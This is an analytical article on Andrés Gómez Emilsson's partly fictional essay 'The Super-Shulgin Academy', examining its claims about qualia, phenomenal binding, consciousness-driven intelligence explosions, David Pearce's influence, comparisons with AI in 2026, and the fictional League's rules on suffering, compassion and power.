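# The Super-Shulgin Academy: Andrés Gómez Emilsson's proposal for an intelligence explosion through consciousness research

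## The essay and the ideas it draws on

The Super-Shulgin Academy is an imaginary research institute of the 2050s whose members explore unusual states of consciousness and try to use what they find to increase intelligence. It comes from a partly fictional essay by Andrés Gómez Emilsson, who writes the blog Qualia Computing. He later co-founded the Qualia Research Institute (QRI), a nonprofit that studies consciousness.

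### A notice from 2054

Gómez Emilsson published *The Super-Shulgin Academy* on his blog on 4 February 2016, with the subtitle "A Singularity I Can Believe In". He asks the reader to imagine 2050, when cars drive themselves, neural networks do part of the work of doctors, and a chatbot can keep up ten rounds of conversation without being recognised as a machine. Supercomputers match the human brain in raw computing power, but nobody has built a machine with human-level intelligence, and people everywhere argue about whether a computer could feel anything. One organisation, the League of Super-Shulgins, exists solely to study consciousness. Most of the essay is a notice from the League's website, signed "The League of Super-Shulgins, 2054", which lists "23 key points" for anyone considering the work.

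The tone of the list keeps changing. Some points are terse theses about the brain, one is a long sermon by the League's unnamed founder, and point 21 is a house rule that everyone goes home at 9 p.m. The last point is an advertisement for scholarships, with directions to ask at "your local consciousness regulation agency". Five years later, one reader asked Gómez Emilsson for a link to the League's website, and another, in Los Angeles, asked for help contacting the agency. It is hard to tell whether either was joking. Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog, described the piece as an "exceptionally weird short story/essay/something-or-other about consciousness". Gómez Emilsson quotes the line in a list of popular articles on Qualia Computing (2016), and protests that he did not introduce the genre.

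Gómez Emilsson presents the claims in the voice of a fictional League and could later disown them, so it is unclear how much of the essay he believes. The footnotes help a little. They are unsigned (the only "Andrés" on the page is in a photo caption), but they read like someone explaining a theory rather than like the League, and they include hedges that the numbered points lack. For example, the League lists one kind of constraint on experience as fact, but according to the note it "may not even exist".

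The comments under the essay on Qualia Computing are better evidence of Gómez Emilsson's own views, because there he argues with readers as himself, under the name "algekalipso". He insists that conscious experience affects behaviour and that the unity of an experience is real. When a reader reports seeing a blend of blue and yellow by looking at one colour with each eye, he answers that such a blend never settles into one stable colour. He also puts forward, as a hypothesis, the League's view that consciousness is the stuff whose behaviour physics describes, and tells his correspondent that he does not expect agreement. He does not defend the League's working hours or its giant cube of connected brains. So the theory of consciousness is his own, while the details of the institute are best taken as fiction. The founder's sermon falls in between. Its concern with suffering recurs throughout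 the rest of the blog, but he never claims the speech as his.

### The vocabulary

In May 2016 another commenter, Carlos Torres Maurer, complained that Gómez Emilsson's use of "phenomenology", "ontology" and "qualia" was extremely confusing, and challenged him to define each word. QRI later published a glossary that provides much of what Torres Maurer asked for.

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red or the sourness of lime. Someone may know all about citric acid and still have to taste a lime to learn what sour is like. A qualia variety is a family of related qualia, such as all colours or all sounds. QRI tentatively places two qualia in the same variety if a person could move from one to the other through a series of just noticeable differences. Blue can change into green this way, but no such path is known from blue to the sound of a trumpet. QRI allows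 that one might exist, in which case it would have to rethink the definition.

The state-space of consciousness is a hypothetical map of all possible experiences, in which similar experiences lie close together. Each point would represent everything a person experiences at one moment. CIELAB, from 1976, is a map of this kind for colour, with one axis from black to white, one from red to green and one from yellow to blue. Nobody has drawn the map of consciousness or knows how many dimensions it would need, or whether that number would be the same everywhere on it.

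Phenomenal binding is the joining of many pieces of information into one experience. When a red bus drives past, different groups of neurons respond to its colour, outline and movement, yet the onlooker sees one moving red bus. QRI uses "local binding" for the joining of the red to the bus, and "global binding" for the fact that the bus, its noise and the pavement all appear within the same experience. Binding can fail, as in people with simultanagnosia, who have trouble perceiving more than one object at a time and may attach the colour of one thing to the shape of another. The theoretical puzzle is why billions of separate cells should form one experience instead of what the essay's narrator calls "mind dust".

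Open Individualism is the view that all conscious beings are the same subject. The philosopher Daniel Kolak coined the name, along with those of its two rivals, Closed Individualism and Empty Individualism. If you and a stranger both have painful dental appointments tomorrow, Closed Individualism, the ordinary view, holds that only the pain of your own appointment will be yours. On Empty Individualism, each moment of experience is a separate subject, so neither pain will belong to the person now dreading the appointment. On Open Individualism, both pains will be yours, because there is only one subject. The League admits that the evidence does not decide the matter, and adopts Open Individualism for practical reasons.

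### The singularity that never took off

In this literature, "singularity" means a point beyond which technical change becomes too fast or too strange for people today to foresee. One route to it is an intelligence explosion, in which gains in intelligence speed up further gains. The British mathematician I. J. Good described this process in 1965. He imagined a machine that could outdo any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, it could design a better machine than people could, and that machine could design a better one still, so people would have to invent only the first.

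In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers gave the name "proportionality thesis" to the premise that keeps such a chain going. Pearce (2020), in *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, states it as the claim that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Whether the increases are proportionate makes a large difference. If each generation designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, the twenty-fifth successor is more than ten times as intelligent as the original. If instead each gain is half the size of the one before (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5), improvement never stops, but the total levels off at about 21 per cent above the starting point, so there is no explosion. Both calculations assume that intelligence can be measured in percentages, which is far from obvious.

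The argument requires only a mind that can make a cleverer mind, and that mind need not be a machine. The League builds on this, hoping that the exploration of consciousness will become self-reinforcing and "go foom", slang for the start of an intelligence explosion.

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil bases his forecast on the exponential growth of computing power and expects humanity to advance with it. In Pearce's summary of the scenario, implants fuse human minds with artificial intelligence, and by about the middle of the century people understand the brain well enough to copy themselves into more durable hardware. Gómez Emilsson sets his story at that time and assumes the hardware Kurzweil predicted, but the singularity does not arrive. A fictional outcome is not evidence against Kurzweil's forecast, so the case against it has to rest on the League's claims about what minds need and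 computers lack, above all binding.

### Shulgin's method

The League is named after Alexander Shulgin (1925–2014), an American biochemist who explored psychoactive compounds independently, for much of his career in a home laboratory. The biographical entry *Alexander Shulgin* credits him with bringing MDMA into wider use in psychotherapy research in the late 1970s, long after other chemists had first made it.

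Shulgin usually took a molecule with known effects, changed one part of its structure, and found out how the change altered the experience. He tried each new compound on himself first. If it seemed worth pursuing, his wife Ann and a small circle of friends also tried it and wrote down what they noticed. They graded the strength of the effect on a shared scale, from a minus sign for no effect up to three plus signs, so that reports on different compounds could be compared. The Shulgins published the results in *PiHKAL* (1991) and *TiHKAL* (1997), each part memoir and part chemical catalogue.

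This is weak evidence by the standards of a clinical trial, because the group was tiny, its members had chosen to take part, and they generally knew what they were taking. The plus signs are also of limited use for mapping consciousness, because they record an experience's strength but not its character, which was left to free prose. But the method did pair small, known changes in a molecule with first-hand reports of their effects, and few laboratories were attempting anything like it. Pearce admires its rigour but concedes that research of this kind remains "risky, mostly unlawful, and unsystematic". Gómez Emilsson's proposed academy would give the same work the support of an institution.

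### What Pearce contributed

David Pearce is a British philosopher best known for *The Hedonistic Imperative*, a 1995 internet manifesto on using biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. In his proposal, people would still have better and worse days and still respond to bad news, but even their worst experiences would be above hedonic zero, the neutral point between pleasant and unpleasant.

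Pearce ties this project to research on consciousness in a 2008 diary entry that Gómez Emilsson has since reposted. He calls his own reading shallow compared with Shulgin's experiments, but doubts that anyone can experiment on themselves responsibly with drugs until biology guarantees their well-being. He would rather see designer brain cells that open up kinds of experience as different from the known ones as sight is from sound. He then asks what civilisation will be like once such experiences are "recruited to play an information-bearing role". Recruitment, meaning the use of a kind of experience in a mental task, became the central idea of the essay eight years later. Pearce is less optimistic about the present. He very much doubts that people who have taken psychedelics are any cleverer on average than people who have not, and he dismisses many altered states as "dross".

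Pearce set out his own version of the intelligence explosion in *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012). He argues that embryo selection and inherited genetic changes would raise intelligence too slowly for an explosion, because the gains would take centuries or millennia to build up. He expects faster gains from adults who edit their own genes. They would simulate each change in software before making it. Each change would leave them a little more capable, and they would then help design better editing tools, which would make the next change easier. His example begins with an experiment in which Joe Tsien and colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene for a receptor involved in learning. The mice learned better but were also more sensitive to pain. A person who copied the change might then want to alter a second gene, one that governs pain, and that could have its own side effects. Pearce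 uses this example to show how complicated the work will get. It also counts against him, because the first improvement leads to a new problem instead of the further improvement his loop depends on. He admits that there will probably be accidents and that proper trials may be impossible.

Pearce's goal is what he calls full-spectrum superintelligence. It would need the kind of reasoning that IQ tests measure, but also binding, a unified self, insight into other minds, a sense of what matters, and the ability to think within many different states of consciousness. He thinks only the first of these would clearly benefit from faster computers. His main reason is a conjecture that the brain binds its contents through very brief quantum states, which an ordinary digital computer cannot use for this purpose. The physicist Max Tegmark has calculated that heat would destroy any such state in the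 brain within about a ten-trillionth of a second. Pearce accepts this estimate and supposes that the mind runs through the states at a corresponding rate. He acknowledges that this is not a mainstream view. If it is wrong, humans might still improve themselves as he describes, but he would lose his main reason for ruling out an intelligence explosion in machines.

Gómez Emilsson's debt to these ideas is documented. By 20 March 2016 he had reproduced Pearce's criteria for full-spectrum superintelligence on Qualia Computing. He also thanks Pearce and a former professor there for helping him overcome his doubts about writing at all.

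The origins of the names are harder to trace. In *The Qualia Explosion*, Pearce sums up full-spectrum superintelligence as "Turing plus Shulgin", with Alan Turing, the founder of computer science, standing for the formal side of mind and Shulgin for the felt side. That text is dated 2012, with revisions noted up to 2026. The earliest copy with a firm date is an extract that Gómez Emilsson reposted in 2018, so the slogan may be older or newer than the essay. QRI credits Pearce with coining "Super-Shulgin Academy", but no use of the phrase by him has surfaced. It does not appear in the 2008 diary entry, *The Biointelligence Explosion*, or *Humans and Intelligent Machines*. He may have used it in conversation or in one of his many social-media posts. QRI's attribution still deserves some weight, since its co-founder wrote the essay and had no obvious motive to credit someone else.

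The American psychologist Thomas Roberts has a related proposal, the Neurosingularity Project, which looks for useful abilities in all states of mind and body. *Mindapps and the Neurosingularity Project*, published in Reality Sandwich, traces its history back at least to William James's 1902 remark about "potential forms of consciousness entirely different" from waking consciousness, a passage Pearce also quotes. Roberts treats psychedelics as one of several techniques for redesigning the mind, whereas Gómez Emilsson named his academy after the psychedelic chemist Alexander Shulgin.

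## The argument that exploring consciousness can raise intelligence

The loop at the centre of the League's notice is something Gómez Emilsson proposes in earnest. On the About page of Qualia Computing he describes it in his own voice. Researchers discover new qualia varieties and work out what each is good for, people recruit them to think better, and the better thinkers discover more. He calls this "perhaps the most important game-changer in the evolution of consciousness". The League's version runs through points 1 to 13 and 15 to 20 of the notice, in no strict logical order. Rearranged, the premises are:

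1. Consciousness does computational work in the brain.
2. Binding is what makes consciousness useful, and an ordinary computer cannot achieve it.
3. Everyday consciousness is a local optimum: it works better than the states close to it, but perhaps not better than every possible state.
4. Improving one mental faculty at a time brings diminishing returns, so a large rise in intelligence would take a new combination of faculties.
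5. Undiscovered qualia varieties exist, and minds could recruit some of them for mental tasks.
6. A mind improved in this way would be better at finding and recruiting further varieties.

The League concludes that the loop "may go foom". It hedges the conclusion more carefully than the premises.

### What colour is supposed to show

The League describes the brain as a solver of constraint satisfaction problems, in which many choices have to fit together at once. In a sudoku, for example, a 7 that suits its row may clash with its column. To see a line drawing as a cube, the brain similarly has to settle which corners are near and which are far, and the answers must agree. Qualia Computing's *A workable solution to the problem of other minds* uses the cube to explain how binding lets a whole affect the character of its parts. Once someone sees a cube, each square looks like one of its sides.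 The League holds that conscious experience solves these problems by running a simulation of the world in which the available moves match those in reality.

Some of the constraints come from the senses and from memory. Others, according to the League, belong to the qualia variety itself. For example, a surface can look bluish green or yellowish green, but nobody sees one that is uniformly both blue and yellow. Blue and yellow dots scattered on grey do not count, because the colour is not uniform. In CIELAB, blue and yellow lie at opposite ends of a single axis. If colour rules out the combination by its nature, a brain that uses colour to label surfaces never has to check for it. A new qualia variety would have different built-in rules and might suit problems for which colour is useless, which is the closest the essay comes to explaining how an unfamiliar feeling could raise intelligence.

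4hodmt, the reader who reported a blue-yellow blend, compared it to the Necker cube, a drawing that flips between two orientations. With effort one can see the cube as "nothing but lines", and 4hodmt thought the blend was a similar in-between state. Gómez Emilsson replied that seeing only lines is not seeing a consistent shape, and that the blend is likewise indeterminate, as in an Escher picture. This is a fair answer, because the claim was about a smooth, stable colour and 4hodmt had admitted that the image was unstable. But Gómez Emilsson's appeal to CIELAB adds little. That colour map gives each colour a single position between blue and yellow, so it cannot represent a colour that is both, whether or not people can see one.

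A later comment by 4hodmt raises a bigger problem for the argument. Another reader had described seeing strange colours on psychedelics, and 4hodmt suggested an explanation based on how the eye works. The cone cells that detect colour respond to overlapping ranges of light, which limits how saturated a colour can look. Colours seen without light would not have that limit. Staring at cyan for a few minutes and then switching to pure red has a similar effect. If this is right, some limits on colour experience come from the eye, not from the nature of colour. The League would have to distinguish these two kinds of limit before it could say what rules a new qualia variety brings with it.

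### Leaving a local optimum

For practical purposes, the League ranks ordinary consciousness far above any other state "on offer", though psychedelic states may be better for appreciating art. Ordinary consciousness supports the step-by-step verbal reasoning that society depends on, and it is good for celebrity gossip and for the SAT, the American college entrance test.

The League uses memory to illustrate the limits of upgrading an existing faculty. Going from 50 per cent to perfect recall would help, but after some point each improvement helps less, and further progress requires "a new network of functionalities". General intelligence also needs many faculties at once. A serious deficit in attention, motivation or working memory can impair the rest, as when someone with a high IQ develops severe schizophrenia.

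That last observation also counts against exploration. A new state of consciousness is likely to disturb several faculties together, and the League itself lists psychosis, panic and delusions among the results of slight changes to the brain. The idea of a local optimum raises a further difficulty, because every small step away from one makes things worse. Explorers would have to become poorer thinkers before they became better ones, and in the meantime there would be no gains to drive the loop.

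The League answers that explorers can always come back to everyday consciousness, which it calls "a robust platform". They could visit a strange state, return, and analyse their notes with a clear head. This would work for cataloguing new qualia, but recruiting them is harder, because they have to become part of the mind that does the reasoning.

The League also thinks better minds must be possible, since natural selection built ours from varieties of qualia that are "barely cooperating". Selection plausibly missed the best possible mind, but it doesn't follow that our minds fall short because they lack unfamiliar kinds of experience.

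### When the loop could take off

As with machines that design their successors, much depends on whether the gains stay the same size from one round to the next. The essay gives no figures, but in an invented example, ten rounds of 10 per cent gains would make the explorers about 2.6 times as able. If the first gain were 10 per cent and each later one were half the one before, they would be only about 1.2 times as able. The League's premise about diminishing returns gives reason to expect the second pattern, unless explorers keep finding new networks of faculties to replace the exhausted ones. Pearce's biointelligence explosion depends on a similar hope about gene editing.

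Point 19 gives two conditions for an intelligence explosion. The first is that researchers can change their own state of consciousness at will, without needing the consent or participation of anyone who is not exploring. The second is a streamlined process that leads from discovering a qualia variety, with its built-in constraints, to using it in a new mental task.

Both conditions affect how long a round takes. Suppose the first round takes a year and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the last. Ten rounds would then take about six and a half years, and the total would stay under ten years however many more followed, which would count as an explosion. But if every round also includes a month's wait for permission, the explorers can never complete more than twelve rounds a year, however intelligent they become. The League's permits for risky research, part of its ethical rules,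 could cause that kind of delay.

The second condition looks harder to meet. Colour is the essay's only developed example of a qualia variety being put to use, and natural selection recruited it. The League names no case in which a person has found a new variety and put it to use, and gives no procedure for doing so.

### A grid of linked brains

Point 20 describes a mind that could meet both conditions, using a model the League calls metaphorical. The mind consists of brains in vats arranged in a cube, N along each side, with each brain joined to its immediate neighbours. If N is 10, there are 1,000 brains. The 512 in the interior have six neighbours each, and the eight at the corners have three.

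The links are supposed to carry messages and also bind the brains they join into one conscious mind. Each link connects the brains' thalami, structures deep in the brain. This fits Gómez Emilsson's suggestion, in a 2015 comment on Qualia Computing, that bound consciousness may reside in the thalamus while the cortex works like a classical computer. Any group of brains can become a single being if links within the group connect them all. Two neighbours can merge on their own, but in a grid of 1,000, brains at opposite corners could merge only as part of a group of at least 28.

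The grid searches for useful qualia. Some brains catalogue the known varieties, while others map the structure of each or work out which can be bound together. Others replace naturally evolved qualia with new ones in a mental task and see whether thinking becomes more efficient. For an experiment, the grid erases the memories of certain brains, prepares them for a particular kind of experience, and adds them to a team that records the effects of the merger from inside and outside. The appeal of recording from inside is that a merged mind could compare two experiences directly, whereas Shulgin's volunteers could only describe theirs to one another.

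The design depends entirely on the bridge, but the essay does not explain how the bridge would work. Gómez Emilsson argues elsewhere on Qualia Computing that a classical system cannot form a true whole, because a change in one part takes time to affect the others. Signals between brains in separate vats would also take time. By his own account, then, a thousand brains exchanging ordinary signals would remain separate minds, and the bridge would have to be a non-classical connection that nobody has built.

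### Could something else do the same work?

The day after the essay appeared on Qualia Computing, a reader named Alexey Turchin objected in a comment that anything that uses the binding properties of qualia for calculation is only "some functional analogue" of qualia. Gómez Emilsson took this as a defence of epiphenomenalism, the view that experience has no effects. On that reading, a mechanism without feeling could replace the qualia and the behaviour would stay the same.

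He replied that people are conscious and talk about it, so consciousness must affect what they do. He also argued that it must have useful properties that the alternatives lack, since otherwise natural selection would have favored the alternatives.

The argument from talk has some force, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if people described experience so well without experience influencing their speech. But the argument shows at most that consciousness does something in humans, and a different mechanism might be able to do the same job. The argument from evolution is weaker. Natural selection modifies what already exists and, by the League's own account, reached a local optimum. The absence of wheels in animals, for example, doesn't show that wheels are useless for transport. The biologist Richard Dawkins, quoted in Good Internet's *Intelligence Minus Cognition*, asks whether life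 on another planet might have evolved the same competence by an "unconscious, zombie trick". Good Internet answers no, but human evolution is a single case and cannot settle the question.

Another reader, Peter Gerdes, objected to the claim on physical grounds. He argued that if scientists found strange arrangements of matter in the brain that provided great computing power exactly when people had certain experiences, they would say the arrangements caused both the computation and the experiences. They would have no reason to think the experiences caused the computation. Gerdes also found it suspiciously convenient that the brain states suited to processing pleasure should feel pleasant, when they might have felt like anything.

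Gómez Emilsson answered that if physics describes the behaviour of qualia, as he believes, then the physical cause and the experience are the same thing. He also gave an argument that doesn't depend on this belief, which distinguishes two kinds of epiphenomenalism. He found "intrinsic" epiphenomenalism plausible, which holds that consciousness adds nothing to the structure of the universe. But he thought "delta epiphenomenalism" was false, because it holds that even the differences between experiences have no effects. If someone sees a blue patch, a bluish-green patch and a red one, and is asked which is the odd one out, their answer depends on how the colours compare in experience, so the differences between them influence behaviour.

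This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the structure of experience has no function, but Gómez Emilsson concedes a lot to Turchin in making it. He says outright that the colours' intrinsic qualities are irrelevant in this example and that only the relations between them matter. A program can store those relations by representing each colour as three coordinates, then measure the distances and pick the odd one out without seeing anything. The rule against blue-yellow is equally easy to copy, since a number cannot be positive and negative at once. This does not refute his further claim that a non-conscious thing could never hold many pieces of information together as a true unity. He calls the alternative inconceivable, but it would be far more persuasive to identify a task that requires such a unity and that no ordinary computer could perform.

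His main evidence that binding is useful comes from cases where it fails, such as simultanagnosia and high doses of ketamine. People in these conditions do perform worse on some tasks, but an injury or drug that disrupts felt unity also disrupts the exchange of information between parts of the brain, and either disruption could explain the poor performance. Research on healthy people further complicates the argument. The Transmitter's *The illusion of AI consciousness* points out that complex, goal-directed human behaviour can unfold without awareness.

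### The essay's 2050 and the AI of 2026

In the essay's 2050, chatbots pass for human over ten exchanges by reading a person's face and searching a library of past conversations, but no machine has human-level intelligence. The real AI of late 2026 is far beyond this. In *Unconscious by default?*, the cognitive scientist Steve Fleming (2026) points to "staggering advances in mathematics" over the previous few weeks as a sign that people now live among "alien intelligences". The Intrinsic Perspective's *Don't dethrone consciousness* describes AI models that complete longer and longer programming tasks and have exhausted all but the hardest official benchmarks.

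The essay's forecast of what computers would be able to do was therefore proved wrong 24 years before its date. It was more accurate about the argument over whether computers feel anything, which in the story "divides the world". In late 2026 Fleming complains of colleagues who make sweeping statements in both directions, from "of course AI is not conscious" to "your AI is probably already conscious".

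The failed forecast matters because Gómez Emilsson based it on a theory. He has long held that digital computers cannot bind. In 2015 he thought an artificial conscious mind would need at least a very special kind of quantum computer. In *Digital Sentience Requires Solving the Boundary Problem* (2022), he wrote that digital computers would remain unconscious until they made use of physical fields. The League adds that general intelligence requires binding. If both claims are true, a digital computer should never become generally intelligent, which is very hard to reconcile with the machines of 2026.

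A defender of the League could reply that these machines are still not generally intelligent. They do lack some things that people have, such as a body and a lasting memory of particular events, both of which Dehaene and Naccache (2026) mention in a commentary on research at the AI company Anthropic. But if "general intelligence" comes to mean whatever computers cannot yet do, no result could count against the League.

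Another possibility is that the machines do bind. Dehaene and Naccache conclude that the machine they discuss approximates the functional architecture of conscious processing, although they warn against drawing close parallels with the human mind. Such an architecture is much closer to Turchin's functional analogue than to what Gómez Emilsson means by binding, which functional resemblance alone would not establish.

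The simplest response is for Gómez Emilsson to give up the claim that general intelligence needs binding, and some of his other writing already supports doing so. Qualia Computing acknowledges that a chatbot without binding could probably pass a Turing test, in which a machine tries to seem human in conversation. In *Costs of Embodiment*, he accepts that a system can reproduce another's inputs and outputs without reproducing its internal causal structure. If the outputs include good proofs and working programs, this is nearly all that Turchin needed.

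A weaker claim, that consciousness makes some kinds of thinking easier or more efficient, would still be defensible. A spoof advertisement on Qualia Computing claims that serial computers can win wherever the model is fixed in advance, but that qualia are "the only viable candidate" for conceiving new models. This may be a serious hypothesis, though the mathematics of 2026 makes "only" hard to defend. *Cel Animation as a Key Metaphor to Model DMT Hallucinations*, an undated post on the same site, is more cautious. Discussing a board game played with beams of light, it suggests that computers can manage carefully designed cases but that physical embodiment "might become necessary above a certain complexity". A claim about efficiency is harder to refute with a list of AI achievements, because computers may be using more resources than brains to do the same things. But it also gives much less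 reason to expect that machines will stall while people exploring consciousness advance rapidly.

### Do intelligence and consciousness come apart?

Many scientists who doubt that computers are conscious see no tension between that doubt and recent progress in AI. Anil Seth, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, grants that present systems are arguably already intelligent. Seth, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi went further in *Nature* in 2026. Fleming reports that they distinguish sharply between intelligence and consciousness and conclude that silicon-based AI is unlikely ever to be conscious, "no matter how intelligent it is". Gómez Emilsson agrees with Tononi that today's computers feel nothing, though he has criticised Tononi's theory of consciousness for assuming a classical account of how information comes together. But separating intelligence from consciousness removes his reason for thinking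 that such computers must be limited.

Fleming objects that the three define intelligence so broadly, as performing functions, that anything an experiment could measure in a machine counts by definition as intelligence and never as a sign of consciousness. Research on humans has instead compared conscious with unconscious processing and linked consciousness to particular functions, such as global availability (information becoming usable across the whole system) and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). Fleming also finds it arbitrary to suppose that only consciousness might depend on overlooked features of biology, when planning and imagination might too.

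The League could still be right if certain abilities need something that brains have and present computers lack, possibly binding. Fleming treats this as an open empirical question, but doubts that such a feature, once identified, would be impossible to reproduce in silicon.

The loop could also work without the binding premise. If conscious experience serves a useful function in human brains, then new kinds of experience might improve human thinking, regardless of what machines can do without them. Experiments on problem solving in altered states bear on that possibility more directly than any result in AI. Without the premise, though, the loop would no longer be the only route to greater intelligence. The Intrinsic Perspective quotes Dawkins raising the difficulty after talking to Claude, Anthropic's AI model: "If these creatures are not conscious, then what the hell is consciousness for?"

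Gómez Emilsson has proposed an experiment that could help to answer him. On Qualia Computing, he suggests replacing the corpus callosum, the fibres that join the two halves of the brain, with synthetic neurons that pass on the same signals. If the person's experience then split in two, he argues, its unity must have depended on more than the transmission of information. Testing the League's claim would also require measuring how well the person could still think. If performance fell although the signals were unchanged, the unity of experience would have contributed to intelligence, but if the person reasoned as well as before, it would have made no difference.

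## The academy's rules on suffering, compassion and power

The League seeks greater intelligence in order to abolish suffering, which was already Pearce's goal, and to solve the hard problem of consciousness, the question of why any physical process should feel like something. The last point of the notice adds lasting world peace to these aims. A group that could set off an intelligence explosion could also do enormous harm, so the League selects its members for compassion and limits the minds they may create and the hours they may work.

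### Moloch and the singleton

Moloch is a name for competitive pressures that lead everyone to an outcome nobody wants. Scott Alexander took it from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* and gave it this meaning in a 2014 essay, *Meditations on Moloch*. GreaterWrong's *Moloch* gives the example of scientists who spend more and more time on grant applications because their rivals do. They all lose time and get no more money than before, but anyone who opts out will soon lose their place to someone who hasn't. Even if they all promised to cap their hours, each would have a reason to break the promise.

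A singleton is a single agent or authority that controls the world at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom says it can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major features of its territory, such as taxation. It could be a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a democratic world republic. Bostrom thinks life from Earth will more likely than not form one eventually. The League's founder worries about a singleton that would take everyone's resources for ages to come.

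Avoiding both dangers is hard because the remedy for one tends to bring on the other. A singleton could end arms races and change what evolution rewards, since no competitor could undercut it. But if it went bad, there would be no neighbouring states to overtake it or take in its emigrants, and with good enough surveillance it might last for ever. Bostrom concludes that singletons can be good, bad or neutral, but the founder does not allow for good or neutral ones. The League admits only people who would sacrifice themselves to prevent a singleton, so it needs some other way to beat Moloch.

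### The Compassion God

The founder's answer, in point 14, is a shared motive. The speech begins with loving all sentient beings and wanting the best for them. The founder argues that anyone who feels this way has to investigate reality honestly and "count and multiply" to help as many beings as possible. As a teenager, the founder experienced a universally loving and curious being, neither male nor female. The being's power mattered less to the founder than the idea that people who shared the experience would all work as if they were one being.

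The founder does not conclude that this being exists. Natural selection has produced so much suffering that a benevolent God, if there is one, must be powerless to stop it, so the League's members will have to build one. They devote their mornings to the Compassion God, a "tulpa" (an imagined companion that seems to have a mind of its own), and act as if he existed until someone can make such a mind out of biological or synthetic parts. He gives each of them a single aim around which to organise their other motives. Following him requires no belief in anything outside oneself. He does not punish anyone, and his followers are not meant to force compassion on each other.

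The League likewise adopts Open Individualism because it expects that view to have the best effects while the evidence remains inconclusive. The founder says that beliefs should "pay rent", and that people may explore one that opens up new kinds of experience without making them worse at judging evidence. On the rationalist blogs that popularised the phrase, a belief pays rent if people can use it to predict what will happen, which also lets them notice when it is wrong. The founder counts a belief as paying rent if it motivates people, but a false belief can do that for a lifetime without their noticing that it is wrong.

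This hardly matters for the Compassion God, because the members know they made him up. They can vow to treat everyone's pain as their own without believing anything doubtful. But Open Individualism is a factual claim that an institute for consciousness research ought to investigate, and members who depend on it for their motivation are badly placed to weigh the evidence against it. The League does call itself non-dogmatic, and would presumably change its mind if the stalemate ended. Gómez Emilsson later seemed less concerned about the evidence, writing in *The Universal Plot* (2017) that the truth of Open Individualism was less relevant for his argument than the fact that people can experience it as true.

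Anyone who adopts a belief for its good effects also has to consider its bad ones. QRI says that Open Individualism can relieve the fear of death, but concedes that it can also lead to "a sort of cosmic solipsism", since a single universal subject has no one else for company. As a compromise, QRI suggests the "Goldilocks Zone of Oneness", in which each person is part of a whole without being all of it, and can still love other people as separate individuals. QRI has not formalized this view but hopes it will help with community-building.

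### Does feeling at one make people cooperate?

Compassion could help people coordinate. In an invented example, 21 researchers each decide whether to work late. Working late gains a researcher 3 points and takes 1 point from each of the other 20. If everyone works late, each gains 3 points and loses 20. Yet a selfish researcher is 3 points better off working late, whatever the others do. A researcher who felt the others' losses as fully as their own would weigh a loss of 20 against a gain of 3 and go home.

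Any weight above 15 per cent on the others' losses would be enough. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* similarly argues that niceness can win if people are 95 per cent selfish rather than completely selfish. If the other 5 per cent is the weight they give to other people's losses, it would be too little in a group of 21 but enough if each late night harmed more than 60 people.

So the founder is right that compassion could get people out of this kind of trap, but it is much less clear that mystical experience would make them compassionate. The founder relies on personal experience, and the notice mentions no experiment. In 2017 Gómez Emilsson pointed to the state produced by MDMA, which he called extremely pro-social, but someone's affection during those few hours is little evidence of how they will behave when a rival is about to publish first. People who all want to end suffering may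 also disagree bitterly about how to do it.

Even one selfish member could exploit the rest. If 20 researchers go home and one stays, that one gains 3 points and loses nothing. *Wireheading Done Right* (2016), published on Qualia Computing six months after the League's notice, discusses this kind of free-riding. In it, Gómez Emilsson suggests that an academy should admit only benevolent researchers as part of its "immune system", and argues that someone who believes in Open Individualism is much less dangerous than someone self-centred. But applicants would have good reason to claim they hold this belief, and he describes no test that would catch a liar.

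### Rules for new minds and working hours

Point 22 of the notice requires every mind the researchers create to be above hedonic zero, with no desire to die and no conceivable malicious desire. Each mind must also be a hedonistic negative utilitarian, meaning it judges actions by how they make beings feel and puts preventing suffering ahead of creating happiness. Researchers need a special permit to explore any state-space that is not intrinsically blissful.

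The permit rule is hard to apply to unknown states. In point 11, the League says nobody can work out from first principles what a different state of consciousness will feel like. Explorers therefore cannot know beforehand whether a new state is blissful, and if they need a permit whenever they are in doubt, they will need one for most real exploration. The hedonic-zero rule also requires someone to measure how another mind feels. This should be possible in principle if, as Gómez Emilsson believes, the pleasantness of an experience is a mathematical property, but he acknowledges that whether an objective answer even exists is highly controversial.

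The required ethic could be dangerous too. On the strictest version of negative utilitarianism, happiness has no value of its own, so a happy mind has no reason to go on living except to relieve suffering elsewhere. A mind that held this view might also decide that ending all life would prevent the most suffering, and try to end it without malice. In a later discussion of antinatalism, the view that being born is a net harm, QRI gives a practical reason to avoid such conclusions. Traits that lead people to have fewer descendants tend to die out, so QRI prefers ways of reducing suffering that do not have this effect.

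Point 21 is the League's most direct defence against Moloch. It forbids any natural or artificial mind to work on theoretically relevant problems except between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. The League thinks nothing is more typical of Moloch than an employer who lets everyone work as long as they like and judges them by results. A law is a better remedy than the grant-writers' promise because people who break it can be punished. The League does not explain how anyone would stop researchers from having ideas outside those hours, and the rule still allows a twelve-hour working day.

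A bigger problem is the law's scope. If it applies only at the Institute, a rival whose machines run all night gets twice the working hours. If it applies to every mind in the world, enforcing it would require a worldwide authority close to a singleton.

### Consent and control

The permits seem to conflict with the League's condition that explorers need no outsider's consent to change their state of consciousness. The conflict would disappear if fellow explorers issued the permits. But the notice doesn't specify who issues them, and it mentions the "local consciousness regulation agency" only as a place to ask about scholarships. If the agency also grants permits, outsiders can block exploration of any state that is not blissful.

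The grid of linked brains raises a more serious question of consent, because its experiments involve erasing the memories of some of the brains. This breaks none of the League's stated rules, since a brain could be happy before and after the erasure and have no wish to die, and no rule requires its consent. On the ordinary view of the self, destroying enough of a person's memory may come close to killing them, but on Open Individualism the one universal subject survives. The League adopted Open Individualism for practical reasons, but the belief happens to weaken an objection to its own experiments. Requiring consent would protect the brains whichever view is true.

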